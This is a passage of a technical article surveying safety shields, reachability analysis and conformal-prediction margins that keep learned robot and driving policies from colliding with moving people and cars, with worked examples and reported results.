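| 0.6 m/s | 95% after 114 million steps | 95% after 277 million steps | 72.3% after 600 million steps |
| 0.8 m/s | 95% after 536 million steps | 88.5% after 1,200 million steps | 0.4% after 1,200 million steps |

*Success rates and training steps, from Park and colleagues.*

When the obstacles' top speed was raised by a third, DODGER needed almost five times as much training. The gap between DODGER and the other methods also widened, which fits the argument that policies need to be trained with their own actions.

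CBF-RL's very poor results are less informative, because Yang and colleagues designed it for fixed obstacles and its penalties add up when there are many obstacles. CBF-RL-Min is a fairer comparison. But DODGER also handles rewards differently, so letting the policy carry out its own actions may not explain all of DODGER's advantage.

The choice of barrier also mattered. When Park and colleagues replaced DODGER's barrier with one based on velocity obstacles, the policy reached the goal in only 23% of episodes, collided in 1% and ran out of time in 76%. It avoided collisions mainly because it made so little progress. With a barrier based on distance, the policy reached the goal in 95% of episodes after 166 million steps, but the robot turned sharply much of the time. That barrier also has to account for relative velocity to work with acceleration commands, so these tests don't show what would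 happen if the barrier ignored the obstacles' motion.

### Walking among people without a shield

Park and colleagues then ran the policy on a real G1 as five pedestrians walked around it. The robot reached its goal without a collision, but h fell below zero three times. Perception errors caused two of these drops. The robot's sensors had merged two people into one obstacle, and the software had treated changes in an obstacle's estimated size as movement. The third drop happened when a pedestrian was walking at about 0.9 m/s, faster than any obstacle in training.

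The barrier requires more than avoiding contact, so h can be negative without a collision. But without a shield running, nothing forces the robot to correct a negative h. Kim, also a co-author of *DODGER*, writes that penalties during training can make a policy "safety-informed" at best, because the policy can still trade safety for reward. In one simulated test, DODGER's policy reached its goal in 97.27% of episodes, a high rate for a crowded scene, but it still failed in about one in 37.

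How much a policy can learn from a barrier also depends on the information it receives about the object. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained a humanoid to dodge balls that reached it in about 0.6 seconds. In simulation, a detailed barrier covering the whole body worked best when the policy received the ball's exact position and velocity. When the policy had only a fixed camera on the robot's head, training with the detailed barrier made it perform worse, and a simpler barrier worked better. With the simpler barrier, a real G1 humanoid avoided the ball and stayed on its feet in 95% of throws.

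DODGER's barrier also assumes that each person keeps walking at the same speed in the same direction. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) relaxes this assumption in a shield with the same kind of barrier. The shield calculates how much h could drop if the obstacle accelerated and turned as hard as it can, and requires the robot's command to compensate for that drop. As with other worst-case methods, a generous limit on how suddenly people can turn or speed up makes the robot keep further away from everyone.

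## Lane changes checked against every lawful move of other cars

Cars on a motorway have fewer options than people on foot, because they drive in lanes and in one direction, and their drivers mostly follow traffic rules. A shield that uses these limits can check a lane change against every lawful move the other cars could make and still leave the agent room to drive.

Engineers call this set-based prediction. The program computes a reachable set for each road user over the next few seconds, instead of predicting a single path as Uber's software did in Tempe.

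### Predicting every lawful move

The designer first sets limits on how hard other vehicles can accelerate, brake and turn. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². After t seconds, it has moved between 20t − 4t² and 20t + t² metres. If it brakes at the limit, it stops after 2.5 seconds and 25 metres.

The program then works out which stretch of road the car could occupy during each interval. It covers whole intervals because, if it checked only single moments, two vehicles could pass through the same spot between checks.

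| Interval | Physically possible | With a speed limit of 22 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | 0 to 21 m | 0 to 21 m |
| 1 to 2 s | 16 to 44 m | 16 to 43 m |
| 2 to 3 s | 24 to 69 m | 24 to 65 m |

*A worked example for one car starting at 0 metres. A real prediction also allows for the car's size and sideways movement.*

The last column shows that the program can shrink these sets by removing moves that break traffic rules. The speed limit makes little difference in the first three seconds. A rule against reversing matters more over longer periods, because without it the car could stop and back up, so its set would also spread backwards along the road.

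Suppose the agent plans to change into this car's lane, covering the stretch from 41 to 66 metres during the second interval. At a constant 20 m/s, that car would get no further than 40 metres in that time, so a program that assumes constant speed would allow the lane change. The set-based check rejects it because the car could lawfully speed up and reach 43 metres.

The shield accepts a manoeuvre only if the agent's path avoids the sets in every interval and ends in a fallback manoeuvre that leads to a lasting safe state.

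### How much distance to keep

When one car follows another in the same lane, this check reduces to a formula. The company Mobileye published the formula in 2017 as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for deciding when a self-driving car is to blame for a crash.

The formula assumes that the car ahead, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at up to b_max. It then stops within a distance of v_f²/(2b_max). The agent is travelling at v and takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at a during that time, so it covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then brakes at b_min or harder and needs at most (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop. The safe distance is everything the agent covers minus what the car ahead covers:

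d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The agent covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking. The car ahead covers 25 metres before it stops, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres.

If the obstacle ahead is stationary instead, the last term is zero and the safe distance is 65.4 metres. A hazard that is moving away can require less room than a fixed one, unlike an approaching cart.

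The safe distance behind the moving car depends heavily on the agent's assumed braking. It falls from 40.4 to 12.8 metres if the agent can also brake at 8 m/s². A designer who overestimates the agent's braking, for instance on a wet road, will let it drive much too close.

### A shield for learned lane changes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) put a set-based shield between a learning agent and simulated motorway traffic. It extended *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018), which used braking distances to rule out unsafe manoeuvres.

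The agent can change to the left or right lane or stay in its own. It receives the distances and relative speeds of up to six surrounding vehicles within 150 metres. For each manoeuvre, a planning program works out possible paths for the next 2.7 seconds and adds full braking at the end. This braking is only a check that the path ends in a state from which the car could stay safe, and the car never carries it out.

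The shield compares these paths with the other vehicles' reachable sets and sets the probability of every unsafe manoeuvre to zero before the policy chooses. This step, called masking, prevents the agent from ever selecting an unsafe manoeuvre, even at the start of training, unlike a shield that corrects the policy's choice afterwards. If no manoeuvre passes the check, the car falls back on a cruise control designed to keep a safe distance indefinitely.

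Krasowski and colleagues used 5.1 hours of traffic recorded at six places on German motorways. To create a task, they removed one car from a recording and put the agent in its place. The agent had to reach the spot where the removed car had ended up, usually about 12.5 seconds later. They used 80% of the tasks for training and the rest for testing.

Agents with the shield caused no collisions in training or testing. They also learned faster than agents without it, which needed three million training steps. In a preliminary comparison without the shield, the best of three learning algorithms reached the goal in 93.5% of the test tasks, and the others in 91.8% and 89.7%. The remaining runs ended in a collision or ran out of time.

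However, the other cars in these tests followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the agent, for example by braking to let it in or closing a gap to keep it out. The tests are a fair check of whether the shield copes with ordinary driving, but they leave out the agent's effect on other drivers.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) is a follow-up for city streets. The agent picks one of three lane choices, one of three directions at the next junction and one of seven levels of acceleration. Because braking to a stop in the middle of a junction is dangerous, the car also has a second fallback: it can accelerate until it has left the junction and then brake.

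While the agent keeps to its lane, this shield checks only the vehicles ahead in that lane and any that could cross its path at a junction. Drivers behind the agent are responsible for keeping their distance. Such rules help keep reachable sets from growing until they cover everything, because the agent doesn't have to stay clear of every place a following car could physically reach. When the agent changes lanes, the shield also checks the vehicles behind the agent in the new lane.

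The shielded agent again caused no collisions in tests on recorded city traffic. Checking lane changes could also help it reach its goal more often than the unshielded agent, perhaps because crashes prevent a car from reaching its goal.

Masking works best when the agent chooses from a short list of manoeuvres. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) covers agents that can choose any steering angle or acceleration within a range. Its method computes how the agent's reachable set depends on its command, and treats the reachable sets of other moving agents as forbidden regions that change over time. Like the robot-arm shields, it then picks the safe command closest to the one the agent proposed.

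### What the guarantee assumes

All these shields depend on correct information about other road users. In the motorway tests, the shield received positions and speeds directly from the recordings. A real car has to estimate them and enlarge the reachable sets to allow for errors. A road user the sensors miss, like the child in Santa Monica before she came into view, has no reachable set unless the shield assumes someone might be hidden there.

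The assumed limits on motion can also be wrong. RSS assumes a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, but a car that hits a lorry stops far more suddenly than its brakes would allow.

Assuming lawful behaviour is riskier still. A set-based shield that excluded unlawful crossings from its predictions could miss someone like Herzberg in Tempe. Dropping a rule makes the predicted sets larger but protects against people who break it, so designers have to decide which rules road users follow reliably enough to assume.

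In their reported results, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff don't consider a collision the agent's fault if another road user caused it by breaking traffic rules. An agent that never causes a collision can therefore still be in one, and the guarantee offers little protection from a driver who is trying to hit it.

### Manoeuvres proposed by a language model

The shield does not depend on how the policy makes its choices, so the policy need not come from reinforcement learning. In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) used a set-based shield with a language model, mainly GPT-4o, released in 2024. Their system, SanDRA, describes the traffic to the model in words. The model returns three manoeuvres in order of preference, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. The shield checks them in that order and accepts the first that passes.

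SanDRA translates each manoeuvre into a logical formula. For example, "accelerate and stay in lane" becomes a requirement that the car accelerate at more than 0.2 m/s² and stay in its present lane at every step. The shield then computes everywhere the car could go while obeying the formula and removes the places that other vehicles could occupy. If nothing is left at some step, the manoeuvre fails the check.

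In one example, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s, and its user had asked it to drive faster. The language model's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane. The shield rejected this because the car ahead left no free space there after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the second choice, moving right at a steady speed, but accepted the third, slowing down in the same lane.

The computed region is slightly larger than the exact one, so the car may be unable to drive the manoeuvre even if some space is left. A planner still has to find a path through that space. SanDRA also computes a fallback in parallel, and uses it if no manoeuvre passes or the language model fails to answer in time.

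Lin and colleagues tested SanDRA in simulated motorway traffic where the other cars reacted to those around them. They compared it with DiLu, an earlier driving system that relies on a language model to check its own decisions, and compared reachable sets with a simpler prediction that every car would keep its current velocity. Some versions of SanDRA also had to obey formal traffic rules on following distance, needless hard braking and speed.

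| System | Four lanes | Four lanes, denser | Five lanes, denser | Steps using the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% | none |
| SanDRA, constant velocity | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 6.5–7.3% |
| SanDRA, constant velocity and traffic rules | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0–26.1% |
| SanDRA, reachable sets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.8–7.9% |
| SanDRA, reachable sets and traffic rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.8–26.9% |

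*Share of runs without a collision, and how often the car used its fallback, from Lin and colleagues.*

With constant-velocity predictions, the shield could approve a manoeuvre that became dangerous when the car ahead braked. Reachable sets prevented this. Adding the traffic rules to the constant-velocity version also prevented nearly all the collisions, probably because a proper following distance leaves room for sudden braking even if the program doesn't predict it.

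Each of the 30 runs per column lasted six seconds. The 90 runs with reachable sets and no traffic rules add up to nine minutes of driving, which is far too little to detect a rare failure. The argument for this version's safety therefore depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

With reachable sets, the traffic rules also increased the use of the fallback to about a quarter of all steps and cut the distance travelled by 16% to 25%. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the agent too close to the car ahead, so it had to brake hard at first to restore a lawful distance. The agent gains options when the rules restrict other drivers, because their reachable sets shrink, but it also has to follow rules that limit its own options.

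The language model's contribution is less clear. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, much too long for a car that makes five decisions a second, and a much smaller model took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.033 seconds, and checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane in random order was faster than using either model. The language model can help choose a sensible manoeuvre or follow a passenger's wishes, but the shield can find a safe one without it.

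### Obstacles that can move anywhere

Lanes and traffic rules keep reachable sets small on the road. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) presents a shield for agents on a small grid without lanes or traffic rules. It is meant to improve on shields that replace every unsafe action with a stop, which can leave an agent standing in front of an obstacle forever.

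The agent learns with Dyna-Q, which keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given cell. The agent also records where its actions led, so it can train in simulation between real moves.

The shield checks whether the agent's plan is safe for the next N steps. If it isn't, the shield copies the Q-values for nearby cells and simulates moves there, replacing unsafe moves with safe ones. It updates the copied Q-values with the results and uses those values to choose the next action. The original Q-values stay the same, so a temporary obstacle doesn't erase what the agent has learned.

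In one test, Jin and colleagues blocked the route the agent had learned. Without a shield, the agent hit the new obstacle. With a shield that could only stop it, the agent stayed stuck. Looking one step ahead with the new shield, the agent found detours that averaged only 6% more steps than the shortest route across several starting cells.

In another test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third time step. The agent started on a detour, turned back when the gate opened, and arrived four steps earlier than an agent that had retrained with the gate. It could react to the gate opening but couldn't plan to arrive at that moment, because the shield simulates future moves on the assumption that obstacles won't change.

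Jin and colleagues prove that their method finds the best safe route only when all obstacles are fixed, the model is complete, and the look-ahead is long enough. If an obstacle can move, the shield also needs to predict every cell the obstacle could occupy at each future step.

Suppose an obstacle can stay still or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step. It could be in any of 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. The grids in these experiments have at most 49 cells, so after three steps the agent would have to avoid more than half of the grid. The agent would be safe in theory but might be unable to reach its goal.

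### Making the predictions narrower

The same objection applies to cars. In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) argue that worst-case assumptions can leave a car hardly able to drive normally in crowded traffic.

A shorter horizon is one way to limit the problem. SanDRA's reachable sets allowed for other cars accelerating or braking at up to 12 m/s², which is extremely cautious. Over the shield's 1.6-second horizon, such a car could end up about 15 metres from where it would be at constant speed, and over 3 seconds, 54 metres. The short horizon helps explain why SanDRA rarely needed its fallback when it didn't also have to obey the traffic rules. A short horizon is safe only if the agent always has a fallback that works beyond it.

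Li and colleagues instead narrow the limits by predicting what the other driver is doing. They sorted recorded driving into six modes, such as slowing down, turning left and going round a roundabout, each with its own range of acceleration and turning. A car turning left, for example, is unlikely to swerve right suddenly, so the agent doesn't have to allow for that. If the driving fits none of the modes, the method uses the car's full physical limits.

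Li and colleagues also let the agent respond as the other car moves. A check against fixed reachable sets tests whether one planned path avoids everything the other car might do. Their method instead computes the states from which the agent couldn't avoid a collision even if it kept responding as well as possible, which rules out fewer situations. The calculation takes hours, so they do it in advance for each mode and store the results. In simulations of a junction and a roundabout, the method avoided most collisions and interfered less with normal driving. But if the program predicts the wrong mode, the limits may be too narrow and the guarantee may not hold.

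Computing reachable sets can also take too long, since the agent has to update them constantly. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) saves time by focusing on how far another vehicle could move towards the agent. Their method took 0.154 seconds per vehicle, compared with 0.457 seconds for the full set. In the directions they reported, it underestimated the vehicle's reach by at most 4.8% compared with the full calculation.

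This set is much smaller in other directions, which gives the agent more room, but the set doesn't contain every possible movement. In Das and Ornik's simulation, the agent moved about 1.7 metres during the 1.65 seconds covered by each prediction, so the other vehicle could meet it somewhere the method wasn't designed to cover. They added a safety margin of 0.28 metres around the sets but do not claim that the sets enclose all possible motion.

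In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that plans two paths at once, one that assumes other cars will keep their present velocity and one that avoids those cars' reachable sets. Both paths share the same first 0.4 seconds. The agent can therefore make progress as long as it keeps the cautious path available, instead of always driving as if the worst were about to happen.

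The agent also learns each driver's acceleration limits as it goes. The limits start at 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² sideways. Whenever a car exceeds its limits, the agent widens them to include the observed acceleration, so it gives an erratic driver more room than a steady one.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a scenario from recorded motorway traffic. A car paused partway through a series of lane changes, then suddenly cut in. They ran the scenario 33 times with each planner, varying the agent's initial distance from that car.

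| Planner | Collisions | Smallest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity only | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| Two paths, worst-case limits | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| One path, learned limits | 0% | 5.61 m | 14.3 m/s |
| Two paths, learned limits | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

*Results for a car cutting in, from Yang and colleagues.*

With two paths, replacing the worst-case limits with learned ones made the agent 23% faster. Learned limits alone didn't help, since the planner that used them with one path was the slowest of all, although it also used a different method of calculation. The planner with two paths and learned limits had no collisions and was nearly as fast as one that ignored the danger. However, this was only one scenario, and the agent came much closer to the other car than it did with worst-case limits.

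The guarantee is also weaker because it holds only while other drivers stay within the limits that the program has learned so far. Under the initial limits, a car can move only 0.8 metres sideways in the four seconds that the agent plans for. This is far less than the width of a lane, so the guarantee does not at first cover the lane change being tested. The program widens the limits once the car begins to swerve, but the agent must still have enough room to respond. The proof for normal driving also requires more than four seconds between such updates, a condition that would fail if a driver swerved repeatedly.

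## Robots in crowds with statistically calibrated safety margins

People on foot don't keep to lanes, and in a crowd their reachable sets soon cover the whole floor. A robot can instead predict where each person will probably walk and add a margin based on how wrong earlier predictions were. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a margin large enough to cover the prediction error with a chosen probability.

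The method works with any predictor, but it assumes future errors will resemble past ones. This assumption can fail in crowds, so adaptive versions keep adjusting the margin as the robot drives. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, trained a simulated robot with adaptive margins. The robot hit someone in 2.93% of runs under its training conditions and in 12.75% when a fifth of the pedestrians could walk at up to 2 m/s.

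### Choosing a margin from past errors

A designer starts by running the predictor on recordings of people walking and measuring how far each prediction was from the person's true position. Each of n separate recordings provides one error. The designer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes as the margin the one at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the accepted chance that a new error will exceed the margin, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 metres, the robot leaves 0.4 metres around the predicted position, in addition to the room the two bodies need.

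The proof requires only that the errors be exchangeable, which means that the 99 old errors and the new one are equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95 and therefore within the margin. The errors can follow any distribution, and the predictor can be poor, although a poor predictor leads to a wide margin.

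The 95% coverage target is an average over all situations. If 95 in 100 people walk straight on and 5 turn suddenly, a margin that covers everyone who walks straight and nobody who turns still meets the target. Coverage can be far too low in situations that are rare in the calibration data, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* (2024). Exact coverage in every situation is impossible with finite data unless the robot assumes that the person could be anywhere.

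### Covering several people at once

A robot usually has to plan several steps ahead around more than one person. With 5 people and 10 steps, it relies on 50 predictions. If each has a 5% chance of missing, at least one miss is quite likely.

The union bound is a simple way to limit the total risk. The chance that at least one prediction misses is never more than the sum of the individual chances, so the designer can divide the accepted 5% by 50 and use α = 0.001 for each prediction. But with 99 errors, the formula then gives rank 100, and there is no 100th error, so the margin has to be infinite.

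| What the 5% risk covers | α for each prediction | Calibration errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one step | 0.05 | 19 |
| One person, ten steps | 0.005 | 199 |
| Five people, ten steps | 0.001 | 999 |

*The smallest number of errors that gives a finite margin.*

With exactly 999 errors, the margin is the largest of them, so a single odd recording can determine how much room the robot leaves. The union bound is also more cautious than necessary because misses tend to occur together. When a person turns, the predictions for all the later steps are usually wrong too.

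*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids dividing the risk among people by calibrating on the largest error in the whole group at each moment. The method still has to add up the risk over time. If a path has k checks and each may fail with probability α, the bound on the probability of any failure along the path is kα. With α = 0.05 and 20 checks, that bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

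### A calibrated shield for a learned policy

*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) uses these margins in a shield for policies trained by reinforcement learning. One network predicts where everyone will be over the next 0.7 seconds. A second network receives the predictions, the margins and the path the policy would take, and outputs replacement commands. It was trained to keep the robot close to the policy's path but outside the margins.

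Most of the shields described so far check or correct each action as the agent runs. This network instead learns its corrections in advance. Training penalises it for entering a margin but does not make entry impossible, so it can still make mistakes. Strawn and colleagues note that their guarantee holds only if the network has learned to satisfy the constraint.

They tested the shield on GA3C, a learned policy, and on ORCA, a rule-based version of reciprocal avoidance.

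| Controller | Collisions | Ran out of time | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| GA3C with shield | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| ORCA with shield | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

*Results of 1,000 simulated runs among four other agents, from Strawn and colleagues.*

The shield cut GA3C's collisions by 80% and made it about 10% slower. For ORCA, which was already cautious, the shield mainly reduced the number of runs that timed out. A shield with margins based on a bell-shaped error distribution covered every true position, but GA3C then took 10.1 seconds to reach its goal.

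Strawn and colleagues chose a risk of 1%, which matches the ten collisions in 1,000 runs, but they had too little calibration data to guarantee it. They divide the 1% by the 80 steps of a typical run, which would require at least 7,999 calibration runs, and they collected 1,000. That is enough for a 99% guarantee over a single seven-step prediction, which needs 699 runs.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot doesn't affect how other agents move. The simulated agents did try to avoid collisions, though prediction errors looked similar whether agents came within 1.5 metres of each other or stayed up to 3.5 metres apart. Some later methods calculate margins that depend on the robot's plan.

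### Widening the margin after a miss

If people start to move differently, old calibration errors may no longer be a good guide. Gibbs and Candès addressed this problem in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), by adjusting the prediction after every observation. Their method changes the value of α used to look up the rank. A simpler version changes the margin directly:

margin ← margin + γ(miss − α)

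Here "miss" is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets how fast the margin changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 metres, the margin grows by 9 cm after a miss and shrinks by 1 cm otherwise. It stays level in the long run only if 10% of errors are misses, which is the target rate.

Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

share of misses = α + (final margin − initial margin) / γT

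If the margin stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The result requires no assumption about how people move and holds even if they repeatedly change their behaviour.

A robot may cross a crowd in about 70 steps. If the margin grows by half a metre in that time, the formula gives a miss rate of about 17% instead of 10%. A robot could also meet the target exactly with very bad margins, such as an infinite margin for nine steps and none on the tenth. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains that the long-run result depends only on the sequence of hits and misses. The size of a miss doesn't affect that result, and neither does the person's distance from the robot.

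*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies adaptive margins to robot planning. The error of a prediction two seconds ahead becomes known only two seconds later, so margins for longer-range predictions always rely on older information. The paper's proof therefore covers only predictions one step ahead.

The margin can also suddenly become so wide that no path satisfies it. Dixit and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee, with an accepted risk of 5%. Their planner had a solution throughout the run in only 80.9% of them, and it never hit the frisbee in those runs. A planner that used a conventional estimate of the uncertainty had a solution in 97.6% of runs. Dixit and colleagues attribute the difference to sudden jumps in the margin when γ is too large, and suggest adding a fallback controller.

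### Training a policy to respect the margins

Yao and colleagues' method includes the margins in the policy's observations and penalises the policy during training for entering them, but the margins don't block any actions.

The simulated robot crosses a 12-metre square with 20 pedestrians, who ignore it in the main tests. A pretrained network predicts each pedestrian's next five positions. For every pedestrian and every step ahead, the program runs the update rule with three values of γ and picks one of the resulting margins at random, favouring the values that have recently worked best. This variant comes from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), which also derives bounds for shorter periods without the designer needing to know how large the changes will be.

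At each step, the program measures how far the robot has intruded into a comfort zone around each person's present position, or into the margins around the next two predicted positions. The cost is 2.5 times the deepest intrusion. For example, if the robot's radius is 0.2 metres, a pedestrian's radius is 0.4 metres and the margin is 0.3 metres, the robot's centre should be at least 0.9 metres from the predicted position. At 0.7 metres, the intrusion is 0.2 metres and the cost is 0.5.

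Training uses PPO-Lagrangian to hold the average cost per episode near a set limit. Yao and colleagues based this cost on intrusions because collisions are too rare to give the policy frequent feedback. As in DODGER, no shield runs after training, so even perfect margins wouldn't guarantee that the robot avoids collisions. The margins covered 90.2% to 92.3% of true positions, slightly above the 90% target.

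Yao and colleagues trained three copies of each learned policy and tested each copy in 1,250 runs per setting. They compared the full method with ORCA, two simpler versions of the method, and CrowdNav++, an earlier learned policy that uses predictions without margins.

| Method | Training conditions | Some fast walkers | Changed pedestrian model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 67.84 / 27.52 | 60.32 / 34.96 | 92.56 / 4.88 | 49.44 / 46.72 |
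| CrowdNav++ | 86.11 / 13.81 | 73.17 / 26.67 | 92.48 / 7.52 | 81.84 / 18.13 |
| No margins | 92.67 / 7.33 | 74.19 / 25.81 | 95.68 / 4.32 | 71.07 / 28.93 |
| Margins as input only | 94.08 / 5.92 | 76.96 / 23.04 | 97.41 / 2.59 | 83.12 / 16.88 |
| Margins and cost limit | 96.93 / 2.93 | 87.17 / 12.75 | 98.96 / 1.04 | 94.13 / 5.71 |

*Success rate / collision rate in percent, from Yao and colleagues. The remaining runs ended in a timeout.*

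Another learned policy, SafeCrowdNav, succeeded in 89.09% of runs in training conditions and 69.71% with fast walkers. A conventional planner that used the margins succeeded in 73.76% and 49.76%, respectively.

With fast walkers, the full method had about half as many collisions as the other learned policies, but its collision rate was more than four times as high as in training conditions. The policy without margins had a higher collision rate in training conditions, and that rate rose by a factor of 3.5 with fast walkers. The full method therefore made the robot safer in both settings but did not reduce the relative increase in collisions.

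The policy with calibrated margins handled groups of pedestrians walking close together better. Its collision rate rose to only 5.71%, while the policy without margins reached 28.93%. CrowdNav++'s results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

The third change made the pedestrians more predictable and the task easier. The pedestrians followed ORCA in training and a "social force" model, which treats people as if they repelled each other, in this test. ORCA's pedestrians turn more sharply and come closer together. All the methods in the table, including those with no margins, did better with the new model, so the nearly perfect scores are weak evidence that the margins adapted.

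### How much of the gain comes from caution

Giving the policy the margins as an input helped a little in training conditions, and the cost limit helped more. But the cost limit also slowed the robot, which took 17.5 seconds on average to reach its goal, compared with 13.4 seconds with the policy that only received the margins.

| Cost limit | Success | Collisions | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
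| 0.4 | 96.96% | 2.80% | 18.5 s |
| 0.6 | 96.72% | 3.04% | 16.2 s |
| 0.8 | 94.56% | 5.44% | 13.6 s |
| 1.2 | 93.76% | 6.24% | 13.0 s |

*Results in training conditions from one training run per limit, from Yao and colleagues.*

With a limit of 0.8, the robot was about as fast as the policy with no limit and had nearly the same collision rate (5.44% against 5.92%). So in training conditions, the method seems to reduce collisions mainly by making the robot take longer, safer routes. In one example, the robot left the crowd at the start of the run, while one using CrowdNav++ headed straight for the goal and ended up surrounded.

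These tests don't include a policy with fixed margins and the same cost limit, so they can't show how much the adaptation contributes. The choice of predictor made little difference. When Yao and colleagues replaced the network with the assumption that everyone moves at constant velocity, the collision rate was 3.73% in training conditions and again 12.75% with fast walkers.

They also ran the policy on a small wheeled robot outdoors. When a person walked in circles around the robot, the predictor did poorly and the longer-range margins grew. After the person stopped, the margins took about three seconds to shrink to almost nothing. These trials were demonstrations and don't provide a collision rate.

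### From good predictions to safe movement

A wide safety margin can leave the planner with no solution. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating the margins as penalties, so the planner can always propose a path. A separate program then checks whether the whole path stays outside the margins. If the path fails, the program checks prepared manoeuvres, such as slowing down or braking while turning. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action.

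CoCoNav also uses a stronger update rule. One part of the margin rises after each miss and falls after each hit, as before. Another part depends on how far the running total of misses exceeds the target. If that excess gets too large, the margin becomes infinite, so the next error is certain to fall within it.

The result is a bound on how often the robot itself comes too close to someone:

share of steps too close ≤ α + r + share of steps with an untracked person or no certified action

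The term r shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T as the run gets longer, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly halves it. The last term can also be large if the robot often fails to find a certified action, which weakens the guarantee.

CoCoNav covers everyone at once by calibrating on the square root of the sum of their squared errors. This avoids the union bound over people, but the margin still grows with the size of the crowd. If 12 people each have an error of 0.1 metres, the combined error is 0.35 metres, and the robot has to allow for that much around each person.

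Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in nine simulated settings with 4 to 12 pedestrians, running ten trials in each. It reached its goal in 83 of 90 runs and had two collisions. A planner that treated Dixit and colleagues' margins as strict constraints had few collisions but often ran out of time. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, that planner averaged 102 seconds per run and CoCoNav averaged 39. Ten trials per setting are too few to estimate a low collision rate, because a robot that collides in a quarter of its runs still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a collision.

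The ordinary update rule treats all misses alike. The margin grows by the same amount whether a prediction was slightly off with nobody nearby or the error led to a crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". They replace the 0 or 1 in the update with

miss × (1 + βc)

where c is the cost of any violation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much severity counts. With β = 4, a miss that leads to a violation with a cost of 0.5 counts as three misses.

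The long-run average of this quantity equals α. So if every violation comes with a miss, violations happen on at most a fraction α of steps, and their average cost is at most α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 4, the cost bound is 0.025. But every violation comes with a miss only if the robot can always find an action that passes its check, and this condition failed in about a fifth of the frisbee simulations.

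Wu and colleagues ran their tests on four standard control problems, none of which includes pedestrians. In one, a car has to get up a hill. With α = 0.1, the ordinary rule violated constraints on 5.98% of steps in that problem and the cost-aware rule on 1.53%, though the cost-aware rule performed slightly worse on the task.

### Margins shaped like ellipses

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, replaced the circular margin with an ellipse. Prediction errors are often larger in one direction than in others, for example when a person's course is clear but their speed is not. A circle that covers errors of 0.6 metres forwards and backwards has an area of 1.13 m². If sideways errors reach only 0.2 metres, an ellipse can cover both directions with an area of 0.38 m². The method estimates the ellipse's direction and proportions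 from each person's past errors, and the adaptive rule sets its overall size.

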